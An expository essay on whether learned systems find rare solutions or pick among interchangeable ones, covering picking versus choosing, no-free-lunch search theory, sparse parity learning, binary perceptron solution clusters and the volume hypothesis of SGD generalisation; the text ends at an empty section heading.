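# How to tell whether a learned system found a rare solution or picked one of many

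## Rare solutions, interchangeable solutions and unstated preferences

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most learned systems today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic that turn an input (a photograph, a question) into an output (a label, a reply). The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions or more. Training starts with random weights, then many times over compares the network's outputs with the examples and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

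When a learned system finds a good solution, people tend to say either that the solution was rare, or that it was one of many that would have worked just as well and another run would have produced a different one.

"Name the prime factor of 8,051 greater than 90" has one correct answer, 97, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. "Name a positive even number below 1,000" has 499 correct answers. If a system replies 97 to the first request, its reply is easy to explain because no other answer is correct. If it replies 614 to the second, the fact that 614 is even doesn't explain why it gave that number rather than one of the other 498 correct answers, which are also even.

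In a trained system, this kind of selection happens twice. Training ends at one setting in weight space (the set of all possible weight settings), out of all those that would have fitted the examples about as well. The trained system then produces one output for each input, though often many others would have been acceptable. For instance, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the reply and repeats.

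Training selects among weight settings for low error on the training examples and, more importantly, on data not used in training (a network that does well on such data is said to generalise). In use, the model selects among possible replies for one that meets the user's request. The first selection shapes the second, because any leaning the model has towards one even number over another is in the weights that training happened to reach.

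### Acceptable sets and reference distributions

The acceptable set contains all the candidates that meet the stated criterion, or that come within a stated tolerance of the best. Loosening the tolerance can enlarge the set even though the candidates and their scores stay the same. Suppose we want the positive whole number whose square is closest to 8,051. The best answer is 90, whose square misses by 49. With a tolerance of zero, 90 is the only acceptable answer. With a tolerance of 100, the square can miss by up to 149, so 89 is also acceptable (it misses by 130). With a tolerance of 200, the limit rises to 249, and 91 is acceptable too (it misses by 230). Members of the acceptable set are near-equal solutions when their scores differ by less than the tolerance, or by less than anyone can measure, as with two trained models whose accuracy matches to within the test's margin of error.

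Whether acceptable candidates are rare is a further matter, and it has no answer until someone says what they are rare among. That is the job of a reference distribution, a probability distribution over candidates that serves as the baseline. The solution density is the probability that one draw from the reference distribution lands in the acceptable set. For the two requests above it comes out like this:

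| Candidates, all equally likely | Density of the answer 97 | Density of the 499 even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 1 to 999 | 1 in 999 | 499 in 999 |
| Whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 499 in 1,000,000 |
| Prime numbers below 100 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 25 |
| The prime factors of 8,051 | 1 in 2 | 0 |

In the first row, even numbers are common and 97 is rare, but in the second row both are rare. A random draw from the primes below 100 is as likely to give an even number as it is to give 97, because 2 is the only even prime.

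The number of solutions is a poor guide to how rare they are. A toy network with 1,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, has 2^1000 possible settings, or roughly 10^301. If one setting in 10^100 fits the data, about 10^201 settings fit, but nobody will ever find one by drawing settings at random. In real networks the weights vary almost continuously, so counting settings is impractical, and the only sensible measure is the probability that a randomly drawn setting fits the data.

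No reference distribution is correct for every purpose. Fermat's method factors a number by writing it as the difference of two squares. To factor 8,051, someone who knows the method starts at 90, the first whole number whose square exceeds 8,051, and sees that 90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7². The factors are therefore 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97. That person finds 97 easily, though it is still only one number in 999. A claim that a system found something rare usually means that it was rare among the candidates before the method or training favored any of them. If the baseline is instead the system's own output, anything the system reliably finds will count as common, so "rare" is no longer a useful description.

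### Reaching the set and selecting within it

The contrast between a needle and an arbitrary pick runs together two questions: how rare the acceptable candidates are, and what selects among them. A little notation keeps them apart. Write *A* for the acceptable set, μ for the reference distribution, and *q* for the distribution of what the system produces over repeated runs. The solution density is μ(*A*). For any acceptable candidate *x*,

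*q*(*x*) = *q*(*A*) × *q*(*x* | *A*).

The first factor on the right is the success rate, the share of runs that end in the acceptable set *A*. Comparing it with μ(*A*) shows how far the system beats a blind draw. The second factor is the share of successful runs that end at *x*. If *A* has at least two members, the first factor can be high or low whatever the value of the second.

An outcome may be explained by a successful search for something rare, an arbitrary choice among acceptable candidates, or an unstated criterion, meaning a feature outside the stated criterion that systematically decides which acceptable candidate comes out. The first explanation can be true alongside either of the others, though people often treat it as a rival to both.

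If the request is instead "name a prime factor of 8,051", both 83 and 97 are acceptable, and a blind draw from the whole numbers up to 8,051 succeeds about once in 4,000 tries. A program that divides 8,051 by 2, 3, 4 and so on, stopping at the first number that goes in exactly, always answers 83. It has found something rare by searching, but it has also applied an unstated criterion, since the request contained no reason to favour the smaller factor. A second program uses Fermat's method, which gives both factors together, and reports one of them by coin toss. It has also found something rare, but it then picked between the two factors without any preference.

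A choice among acceptable answers is arbitrary when nothing in the stated criterion explains it. Both programs choose arbitrarily in this sense, but only the first follows a rule that would let an observer predict its answer. A user who sees a single reply of 83 cannot tell which program produced it.

With more serious requests the unstated criterion can carry most of the weight. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) works through a prompt about a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, student B has 8.7 and severe need, and the prompt asks who should receive the money. The facts leave both answers open. A rule that ranks by merit gives A, and a rule that ranks by need gives B. The paper represents the model's reply as

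*y* = arg max *V*_θ(*a*, *x*), over all *a* in *S*_x,

where *x* is the prompt, *S*_x is the set of admissible answers, *V* is a function that scores them and θ stands for the selection criterion. If the user supplied θ, the answer can be correct relative to it. If θ is hidden, the answer may be useful, but it is biased.

The paper also claims that selecting one answer from many requires some ordering principle. That seems too strong, because a coin toss could also select one. The formula also fits any single reply, since that reply is the maximum if it scores 1 and every other answer scores 0. Evidence for a hidden criterion has to come from many cases in which the same scoring predicts the outcome. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a regularity of this kind. It finds that models selecting from ready-made allocations take the one with the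 greatest total welfare far more often than the standard alternatives, although this is not their default when they compose an allocation themselves.

Some philosophers would resist calling any of this a choice. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) considers a language model that recommends Lisbon or Barcelona for a holiday, and finds it unclear in what sense the model chooses, since it has no aim of its own to eat seafood or enjoy good weather. Using the words "selection" and "criterion" doesn't settle that dispute, because they concern only which candidate the system produces and whether some feature predicts it.

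### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave the distinction its standard names for human agents in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes their definition in *Picking vs. Choosing*. People choose when their taking one of the alternatives is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", and pick when they are indifferent between the alternatives, so their preferences give them no reason to take one over another.

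Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting* illustrates picking with a bowl of candies that look identical. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none, so you have a reason to take a candy but no reason to take any particular one. Leibniz held that a choice must have some reason behind it, and concluded that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice".

The story of Buridan's ass presents the same thought as a paradox. A hungry donkey stands midway between two identical piles of hay, finds no reason to prefer either, and starves. The story is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, whose determinism it mocks, but Al-Ghazali had earlier told of a hungry man with two identical dates. The donkey's mistake is to wait for a reason to prefer one pile. It already has an excellent reason to eat from either, and it can do so without preferring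 one. *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* defends this reply by arguing first that an agent can choose when no option is better than the others, and then that doing so is perfectly reasonable.

Richard Pettigrew, reviewing *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, explains why the 1977 paper argues that picking is not uncommon, even though identical piles of hay are. A person can pick between alternatives that differ, as long as the differences they know about have no bearing on value or they don't know the differences. The numbers 614 and 42 differ in many ways, but none of them matters to someone who asked for an even number. A pick can also have important consequences, because Ullmann-Margalit insists that the symmetry of the reasons defines picking.

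The scholarship case is different because each student has something the other lacks, and the reasons on the two sides do not obviously cancel. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses such "hard cases", in which reasons support every option but do not settle the choice when the agent compares them. One way to tell the two kinds of case apart is to improve one option slightly. Taping a penny to one of the candies would settle the choice, but raising student A's average from 9.5 to 9.6 probably would not. An acceptable set can present either kind of case, but its members are interchangeable only when they are like the candies.

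People who often face ties tend to adopt a rule for breaking them. Pettigrew's example is a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup from a row of near-identical ones. The shopper has this habit because they are indifferent between the cans, so it does not show that they prefer the left-hand ones. Pettigrew notes that the 1977 paper uses this point in a footnote against the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they take.

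In *A model of choice from lists*, the economists Rubinstein and Salant formalise this kind of rule. Their decision maker meets the alternatives one after another in a list, and they show that a decision maker satisfies two simple axioms exactly when they choose the first, or the last, of the best alternatives. A preference relation determines which alternatives are best, and position in the list breaks ties. Position is then an unstated criterion, since it systematically decides the outcome, but it involves no preference about the alternatives themselves. "Unstated criterion" is therefore a broader term than "unstated preference", and an observer who finds a steady bias still has to determine whether it reflects a preference.

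### Why an arbitrary pick still has causes

A pick made without a reason still has causes, and it need not be pure chance. The political theorist Peter Stone writes in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (2014) that "Human behaviour, like everything else, has causes," and that most of the time those causes can also serve as reasons. Sometimes the reasons don't single out an option, and the agent has to fall back on something else. Stone lists picking, randomising, deferring and judging, and each of these has causes too. A program's random draws, for example, usually come from an algorithm that computes them from a starting number, so an engineer may know exactly what caused an arbitrary output and still have no reason to give for it.

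The causes are harder to trace in people, but Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) recorded some evidence of them in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. Eighteen participants pressed a key to choose one charity from each pair they saw. In some blocks, the charity they chose stood to receive $1,000. In others, both charities received $500 whichever key they pressed. When the choice affected the donations, participants took 2.33 seconds on average, and their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities with a consistency of 0.91. When it didn't, they took 0.99 seconds and their consistency was 0.52, where chance is 0.5.

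Scalp recordings also differed. A slow electrical build-up, the readiness potential, came before the arbitrary key presses but was missing, or too weak to establish, before the deliberate ones. The researchers' model treats the build-up as noise, in which small random fluctuations in the brain add up until their total crosses a threshold and triggers the movement. On that account, the arbitrary press has a cause unrelated to the merits of the charities.

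The arbitrary presses matched participants' ratings slightly more often when they had rated one charity far above the other (0.54) than when the ratings were close (0.49), though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. If the effect is real, some people's preferences slightly influenced their choice even when it could make no difference.

A pick doesn't have to be uniformly random either. *Why Be Random?* cites *Picking and Choosing*, among other works, in a debate over whether an agent in the donkey's position has positive reason to want a randomising device. It notes that any way of breaking the symmetry, random or not, is acceptable from the standpoint of decision theory. A system that always answers 614 meets the request for an even number as well as one that spreads its answers evenly over all 499, and language models do have favourite numbers.

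In *Choosing at random*, Haigh (2002) argues that lottery players who think they are picking numbers at random probably are not, and that this is likely to affect how much they win. Every combination has the same chance of coming up, but where winners share a prize, a player with popular numbers has to split it with more people. The tickets are therefore interchangeable only to a player who cares about the chance of winning and not the size of the prize.

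## What search theory says about one solution and many

Search theorists study the needle-in-a-haystack function, whose value is 1 at one candidate, the needle, and 0 at every other. The searcher has to find the needle by probing, which means picking a candidate and reading off its value. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, point out that a probe will generally return 0 and so give no clue to where the needle is. The value is 0 whether a candidate differs from the needle in one digit or in every digit, so a miss rules out only the candidate probed, just as a losing lottery ticket rules out only one combination.

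### Searching without clues

Suppose there are *N* candidates, *m* of them are solutions, and the searcher never probes the same candidate twice. If the solutions are equally likely to be anywhere, the expected number of probes up to and including the first success is

(*N* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

Igel and Toussaint state this formula in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* and cite their earlier paper, *Neutrality and Self-Adaptation* (2003), for the proof. It also follows from a short argument. If the candidates are listed in the order the searcher will probe them, the *m* solutions divide the *N* − *m* failures into *m* + 1 stretches, some possibly empty: one before the first solution, one after the last, and one between each pair of consecutive solutions. By symmetry, every stretch has the same average length, (*N* − *m*)/(*m* + 1). The searcher must probe the whole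 first stretch and then one more candidate to reach a solution, which gives the formula.

There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1). If only one is a solution, a blind search takes about 524,000 probes on average. If 1,023 are solutions, it takes about 1,024, even though more than 99.9 percent of the strings are still failures.

When *m* is large, the formula gives approximately *N*/*m*, or one divided by the solution density. Lengthening the strings from 20 bits to 30 gives 1,024 times as many candidates, but if there are also 1,024 times as many solutions, the expected number of probes rises only from 1,024 to 1,025. Igel and Toussaint derived the formula to study this kind of redundancy, in which many encodings represent the same thing. It is common in neural networks, where swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives a new point in weight space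 but leaves every output unchanged. If redundancy multiplies solutions and failures by the same factor, a blind search takes about as long as before.

The formula holds for any method that never repeats a probe, because it averages over every possible placement of the solutions. It follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies to sets of problems that stay the same when the candidates are shuffled. Averaged over such a set, all non-repeating methods do equally well. Igel and Toussaint show that most sets of problems that matter in practice are not like this. Usually some candidates are neighbours, and values cannot jump by the greatest possible amount between neighbours. Shuffling the candidates would break that rule, so the theorem does not apply and one method can beat another.

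A simple description doesn't guarantee that a problem is easy to search. Everitt and colleagues showed this by giving more weight to functions that a short computer program can generate. Needle functions count as simple because a program for one needs little more than the needle's position, which takes 20 bits in the example above. These functions keep enough weight in the average that the expected number of probes still grows in proportion to *N*, whatever the method. Everitt and colleagues stress that the constant of proportionality may be tiny, so the result still allows large differences between methods.

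### What feedback changes

A searcher can find the same single solution much faster if each probe reveals how many of the 20 bits are right. The searcher starts with any string and notes its count, then flips each bit in turn, keeping the change if the count rises and undoing it if the count falls. This finds the solution in at most 21 probes, about 25,000 times fewer than the blind search needs on average, even though the solution is still one string among 1,048,576.

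Researchers call this second problem OneMax because its simplest form is to maximise the number of ones. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey, explains the difference in terms of information. Identifying one string among 1,048,576 takes 20 bits, and a probe with *k* possible results supplies at most log₂ *k* bits. A OneMax probe has 21 possible results, so it can supply up to 4.4 bits. A needle probe has two, so it would supply one bit if they were equally likely. But the first probe has a 1,048,575 in 1,048,576 chance of returning 0, so on average it supplies only about 0.00002 bits.

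A searcher can solve OneMax faster than by testing one bit at a time. *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012) cites a 1960s result by Erdős and Rényi on weighing coins, which shows that about 2*n*/log *n* well-chosen probes can identify a long hidden string of *n* bits. On the needle function, no method relying on probes alone can beat blind search on average. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) cites a proof by Droste, Jansen and Wegener that such methods need an average of at least 2^(*n*−1) + 0.5 probes, which is 524,288.5 for 20 bits.

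The same contrast appears when one algorithm is run on both problems. The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps a single string, makes a copy in which each bit flips with probability 1/*n*, and adopts the copy unless it scores worse. Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, report that OneMax is the easiest of all functions with a single best string for this algorithm, while the needle function is particularly difficult. Doerr (2021), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, gives runtimes of about 1.58 × 2^*n* steps on the needle function and about 2.72 × *n* × ln *n* on OneMax. On the needle function, the algorithm is slower than checking every string in a list, partly because more than a third of its copies have no flipped bits and so repeat the previous test.

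| Method, on strings of 20 bits | Solutions | What a probe reveals | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, without repetition | 1 | Solution or not | 524,288.5 on average |
| Blind, without repetition | 1,023 | Solution or not | 1,024 on average |
| Simple evolutionary algorithm | 1 | Solution or not | roughly 1.7 million on average |
| Simple evolutionary algorithm | 1 | Number of right bits | roughly 160 on average |
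| One bit at a time | 1 | Number of right bits | 21 at most |

(The figures for the evolutionary algorithm come from formulas for long strings, so at 20 bits they are only rough.)

A unique solution is therefore not necessarily hard to find. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* points out that the best possible method for any single function needs just one probe, because some method happens to start at the solution. Difficulty only makes sense for a family of problems whose solutions lie in different places. Similarly, a learned system's correct answer to one hard question might come from a search or from something already built in. An observer can start to tell which by changing the question so that the correct answer changes.

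### Networks that learn hidden parities

Training usually gives a network much better feedback than the needle function gives a searcher, but on some tasks the feedback looks almost as uninformative. In the sparse parity problem, each input is a string of *n* random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in *k* hidden positions are ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees strings with their labels and has to work out which positions matter. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

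Partial success earns nothing here. A learner who has two of the three positions right and the third wrong predicts the label no better than a coin toss, since the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. The difficulty isn't a shortage of data. Each wrong set of positions agrees with a random example only half the time, so 25 examples would nearly always eliminate all 19,599 wrong sets. What takes effort is the computation. Methods that learn only from approximate averages over the data, a class that covers ordinary network training when the labels contain some noise, need a number of steps that grows roughly like *n* to a power proportional to *k*. (If the labels contain no errors at all, a method from school algebra, Gaussian elimination, solves the problem quickly, so the hardness is relative to the kind of method.)

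In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on this problem with up to 30 bits and up to four hidden positions. They used 15 main network designs, some with a single neuron and some with a thousand, and batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples per training step. For every combination, at least one step size led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings in at least 5 of 25 runs. With most designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

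Barak and colleagues tested whether the network was searching at random, as a curve like that suggests, by looking at the distribution of success times over a million runs. The average time to success wasn't enough to tell, because testing sets of positions one after another would also take about *n*^*k* steps. If each step were an independent guess, success would be most likely at the first step, and about 1 percent of runs, or 10,000, would finish within a hundredth of the average time. The histograms had long tails of slow runs but no successes near the start.

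Other observations also suggested that training was not a blind search. Runs that started from the same initial weights but used different random examples took similar times, so the timing depended mostly on the initial weights and little on chance during training. Making the network wider stopped helping beyond a certain size, whereas a blind search would keep getting faster with more parallel guesses. On larger problems, training times grew faster than the power law that fitted the small ones, which would not happen with exhaustive search.

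Training instead makes slow progress that doesn't show up in the error. It moves each weight according to the gradient, the direction of change that reduces the error fastest, and the gradient can contain information about the hidden positions. Suppose a single neuron adds up its inputs, written as +1 and −1, and passes on the total if it is positive. If all its weights start at the same value, the average gradient for each weight depends on how strongly the neuron's on-off state correlates with the parity multiplied by that weight's input bit. Multiplying by one of the hidden *k* bits cancels that bit and leaves a parity of *k* − 1 bits, while multiplying by any other bit adds it and gives a parity of *k* + 1 bits. The neuron is on when most of its inputs are +1, and this majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity.

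One can work this out by hand for five bits, two of them hidden. The first average update raises the weights on the two hidden bits by 3/16 of the step size and lowers the other three by 1/16. The neuron still cannot compute the parity, so its predictions are no better than before, but anyone who inspected its weights could identify the hidden bits. Barak and colleagues call the difference in correlation a Fourier gap. The gap shrinks roughly like *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2) as the problem grows, and telling it apart from random noise takes on the order of *n*^(*k*−1) examples, which explains why the wait is long and why it isn't a matter of luck.

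The researchers followed the build-up in full networks by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This number grew steadily while the error curve was flat, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on pure noise. Their main theorem for standard networks requires a special choice of initial weights and very large batches, but in their experiments training succeeded even with one example at a time. They also proved that an idealised network has an error of at least 49 percent for nearly all the time before it converges.

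This is a clear case of a successful search for a rare solution. Barak and colleagues estimate that the chance of a random initial network being close to a correct solution falls exponentially with *n*. Training reaches a correct solution far more often than that chance would predict, by accumulating a weak signal.

According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), Kou and colleagues later showed that a variant of the usual training method can learn a parity of *k* bits using only the signs of the gradient. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*, but each step needs a batch of about *n*^(*k*−1) examples. The total matches the conjectured lower bound. The 2025 paper also notes that revealing one hidden bit turns a parity of three bits into an easier parity of two. A partial hint therefore helps a great deal on this problem, even though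 a partly correct guess gets no credit.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) qualifies the finding about width by proving that a wider network can work with coarser feedback if each neuron adds up only a small pool of inputs. For three hidden bits, the signal is inversely proportional to the pool's size, so pools of 10 inputs give a signal about ten times as strong as pools of 100. Smaller pools require more neurons, because for each hidden bit some pool has to contain all the other hidden bits. The result applies to one round of gradient information, not to ordinary training from start to finish.

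A smoothly falling total error can mislead in the opposite way to a flat error curve, by hiding sudden improvements on individual tasks. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), a network learned many parity tasks together. Its error on each task fell sharply, at a different time for each, while the weighted total declined smoothly over a period 22.6 times as long as the drop on the median task. Progress on the test data can also lag behind progress on the training data. When Barak and colleagues limited the number of examples, networks first memorised them and only much later began to generalise, an effect known as grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) credits Merrill and colleagues (2023) with the same observation on sparse parity.

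### A model with very many solutions

In the sparse parity problem, only one set of positions is right. The binary perceptron has an enormous number of solutions, and the puzzle is which of them an algorithm reaches. A perceptron is one of the simplest neural networks. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products, and gives one label if the sum is at least zero and another if it isn't. In the binary version, every weight must be +1 or −1, so *N* weights have 2^*N* possible settings.

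The task uses *M* lists of *N* random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A setting of the weights is a solution if the weighted sum of every list is at least zero. For the list (0.5, −1.2, 0.3), the setting (+1, −1, +1) gives 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.0 and passes, while (−1, +1, +1) gives −1.4 and fails. The ratio α = *M*/*N*, called the constraint density, determines how hard the task is.

Each list rules out half of all settings, so the average number of solutions is 2^(*N*−*M*). With 1,000 weights and 500 lists, that is 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, but only one setting in 2^500 is a solution. As the density rises, solutions run out at about α = 0.833. Krauth and Mézard predicted this value in 1989, and *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2025) reports that recent proofs confirm it, subject to an explicit numerical condition.

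Physicists calculated long ago that almost all of these solutions are isolated. Getting from a typical solution to the nearest other one means flipping a fraction of the weights that doesn't shrink as the network grows. Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, compare the landscape to a golf course, with small holes far apart and nothing nearby to guide the ball. Quite simple algorithms still find solutions quickly at densities up to about 0.75, even though methods that improve a setting step by step would be expected to fail in such a landscape, and some do get stuck.

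Physicists' proposed explanation is that these algorithms find atypical solutions. Most solutions are isolated, but in rare regions they are packed closely together, and the algorithms end up in those regions. Such a region is much easier for a method that moves in small steps to find than an isolated solution, even if it contains a negligible share of all solutions.

Local entropy is the quantity that measures this crowding. Pick a reference setting and a distance *r*, count the solutions that differ from the reference in exactly *rN* of the weights, take the logarithm of the count, and divide by *N*. In a network with 1,000 weights, about 2.6 × 10^23 settings differ from any given one in exactly 10 weights. If all of them were solutions, the local entropy at that distance would be 0.054, the highest possible value. In the densest regions it comes close to this limit at short distances.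 Around an isolated solution there is nothing to count until the distance becomes large. (Researchers use several versions of the definition, which differ mainly in how they choose the reference and average over it.)

How local entropy changes with distance from the centre of a dense region also matters. If it keeps rising, solutions remain plentiful all the way out. If it rises, falls and rises again, the region is a separate cluster surrounded by a sparse zone. Researchers conjecture that finding a solution is easy when entropy rises steadily in at least some of these rare regions, and becomes hard when no such regions are left.

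### What is proved about the perceptron

Most of the rigorous results concern a symmetric version, in which each weighted sum must lie between −*K* and +*K*. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2023) lists the main ones. Perkins and Xu, and separately Abbe, Li and Sly, proved that a solution drawn uniformly at random is almost certainly isolated. Abbe and colleagues then proved that large connected clusters also exist at every density that has solutions. Li and colleagues add that, at low densities, fast algorithms provably find solutions in the clustered part, whose share of all solutions shrinks to zero as the network grows. For the original, one-sided model, the isolation of typical solutions is still a conjecture.

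The detailed picture of the dense regions relies largely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that has an excellent record but has not been proved valid in general. In a 2019 paper, Baldassi and colleagues proved, apart from one numerical step, that exponentially many pairs of solutions lie at any chosen distance from each other when the density is low enough. A dense region needs groups of any size with this property, and for large groups they had to rely on the replica method.

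Barbier and colleagues got further by starting from solutions that satisfy stricter limits than the task requires. Such a solution has slack, so it often remains valid after a few weights are flipped, and exponentially many other solutions surround it. Their formula for the local entropy holds at low densities, given an assumption about how much the entropy varies between random examples. They used it to calculate that the entropy rises steadily with distance when the limits are wider than about 1.43 × √(α/ln(1/α)), in units of the sum's typical size. When the limits are narrower than about 1.24 times the same square root, no solutions exist at some distances.

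These formulas apply as the density goes to zero, but substituting α = 0.01 gives a sense of scale. The landscape breaks up when *K* falls to between 0.07 and 0.06, but solutions exist until *K* is about 10^−30. Over nearly all of that range, no one knows a fast way to find them. Gamarnik and colleagues had already proved that a wide class of efficient algorithms fails once *K* falls below a constant times √(α/ln(1/α)), the same quantity as in the entropy calculation. This match supports the conjecture about local entropy but does not prove it.

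In work published in 2025, Li and colleagues narrowed the gap between how algorithms perform on the one-sided model and what has been proved about them. They analysed a two-stage method. The first stage lets the weights take any value between −1 and +1 and moves as far as the constraints allow in a random direction, which leaves many weights at exactly +1 or −1. The second stage takes a random walk that fixes the remaining weights at +1 or −1 without breaking any constraint. They proved that this method works up to a density of 0.1, compared with 0.005 for the previous best guarantee.

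They also varied the threshold that each sum has to reach. Their method succeeds at almost every density at which solutions exist when the threshold is high, but when it is far below zero, so that each constraint is easy to satisfy, solutions exist at much higher densities than the method can handle. They showed that another wide class of algorithms, those whose output changes little when the examples change a little, fails at almost the same density. So making each constraint easier can widen the range of densities at which solutions exist but these algorithms can't find them.

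Two 2025 papers by Mihailo Stojnic place the limit of fast algorithms just below 0.78 in the zero-threshold case. In *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, Stojnic computed that local entropy breaks down at a density between 0.77 and 0.78, while the best available algorithms work at densities of 0.75 to 0.77. Later that year, in *Binary perceptron computational gap*, a different calculation gave 0.7764.

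| Constraint density α (one-sided model, threshold zero) | What happens there | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Limit of the 1998 guarantee for a fast algorithm | Proof |
| 0.1 | Limit of the 2025 guarantee | Proof |
| 0.75 to 0.77 | Best algorithms stop succeeding | Simulation |
| 0.77 to 0.78 | Local entropy breaks down | Calculation |
| 0.833 | Solutions cease to exist | Proof, given a numerical condition |

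The striking agreement between the third and fourth rows doesn't prove that fast algorithms must fail between 0.78 and 0.833. Stojnic says it is still an open question whether the gap exists. He also notes that finding the shortest path through a network is easy, even though its solutions can show the kind of gap in distances that researchers often take as a sign of hardness.

### Typical solutions and the ones that algorithms find

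If a system drew uniformly from the acceptable set *A*, the solution it found would probably have any given property that most solutions have. This inference fails badly on the binary perceptron, where nearly all solutions are isolated but the algorithms return solutions from crowded regions. The distribution of successful runs over the acceptable set, written *q*(*x* | *A*), therefore puts almost all its probability on a vanishing fraction of *A*. Inferring what most solutions are like from the ones found is just as easy a mistake to make, because a large collection of trained networks shows what training produces and may reveal very little about the other networks that would have fitted the data.

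In *Learning through atypical phase transitions in overparameterized neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2022) studied how well different solutions generalise, using a perceptron that learns from examples labelled by a simpler hidden network. By their calculation, isolated solutions are exponentially more numerous but generalise poorly, while those in wide, dense regions generalise well. The dense regions appear once the network has enough weights relative to the number of examples, but isolated solutions remain the majority.

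The four algorithms tested on this model ranged from one designed to sample all solutions evenly to one designed to find dense regions. None found a solution before the dense regions appeared, although isolated solutions already existed. In principle, an algorithm that samples evenly would return an isolated solution, but it would need time exponential in the size of the network, so in practice this happens only in small networks. The calculations are not rigorous, and weights restricted to +1 and −1 are very different from those of a modern network, but numerical tests on more realistic networks gave results consistent with these findings.

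The stated criterion is only that the network fit its examples, which doesn't favour solutions with many neighbours. But the number of neighbours strongly influences which solutions the algorithms find, so it acts as an unstated criterion. This effect results from how the algorithms move through weight space, and nobody needs to have intended it. A dense region contains exponentially many solutions, and the one a particular run reaches may still be arbitrary.

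## How much of weight space holds networks that generalise

On the binary perceptron, algorithms return solutions from dense regions that hold a vanishing share of all solutions. The volume hypothesis is that ordinary neural networks are different, and that the weight settings that generalise fill most of the space of settings that fit the training data. Training would then only have to find a fit, because nearly any fit would do well on new data.

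"Volume" here means probability under a reference distribution, usually a uniform distribution over some range of weights or the distribution used to initialise them for training. The hypothesis concerns how much of the volume that fits the training data also generalises. That volume can be extremely small even if nearly all of it generalises.

### Drawing weights until a network fits

The most direct test is guess-and-check, which draws every weight at random and repeats until a network labels all the training examples correctly. Each guess is independent, so the first network to succeed is an unbiased sample of all those that fit. But the method is slow. A network that labelled images by coin toss would get 16 examples all right once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion.

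In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022), Chiang, Ni and colleagues compared this method with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of training, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. They found that the two methods reached comparable accuracy on new data when there were few training examples. According to the slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network was LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights. It had to tell two kinds of image apart after seeing between 2 and 32 examples from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The same network can fit its training examples perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the examples did not guarantee accuracy on new ones.

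Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks by loss, the error score that training reduces, and compared SGD with guess-and-check only among networks with similar losses. In the slides, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this sorting, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match to the starting weights. In these networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten multiplies the outputs by ten and leaves every label unchanged, so the range of the random weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, but it strongly affects SGD. Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, which produce large outputs. If the correct label's score exceeds the wrong one's by a margin *m*, the gradient from that example is proportional to 1/(1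 + e^*m*). This factor is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and about two billionths at a margin of 20, so with large outputs, training practically stops once the labels are right.

Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks trained by SGD and 2,000 found by guess-and-check, all of which correctly labelled 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the earlier starting weights, the SGD networks averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new digits and the guess-and-check networks 82.8 percent. With Kaiming initialisation, the usual way of scaling starting weights, the SGD average rose to 96.3 percent, while the guess-and-check average hardly changed.

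When SGD started from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted all 16 examples, it still improved nearly all of them on new digits. The loss keeps falling as the margins grow, even after every label is right, and SGD ended at networks whose decision boundaries lay farther from the examples. On this task, then, SGD favours a small part of the volume of weight space that fits the examples, and that part generalises better than the rest.

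### Counting networks with a random walk

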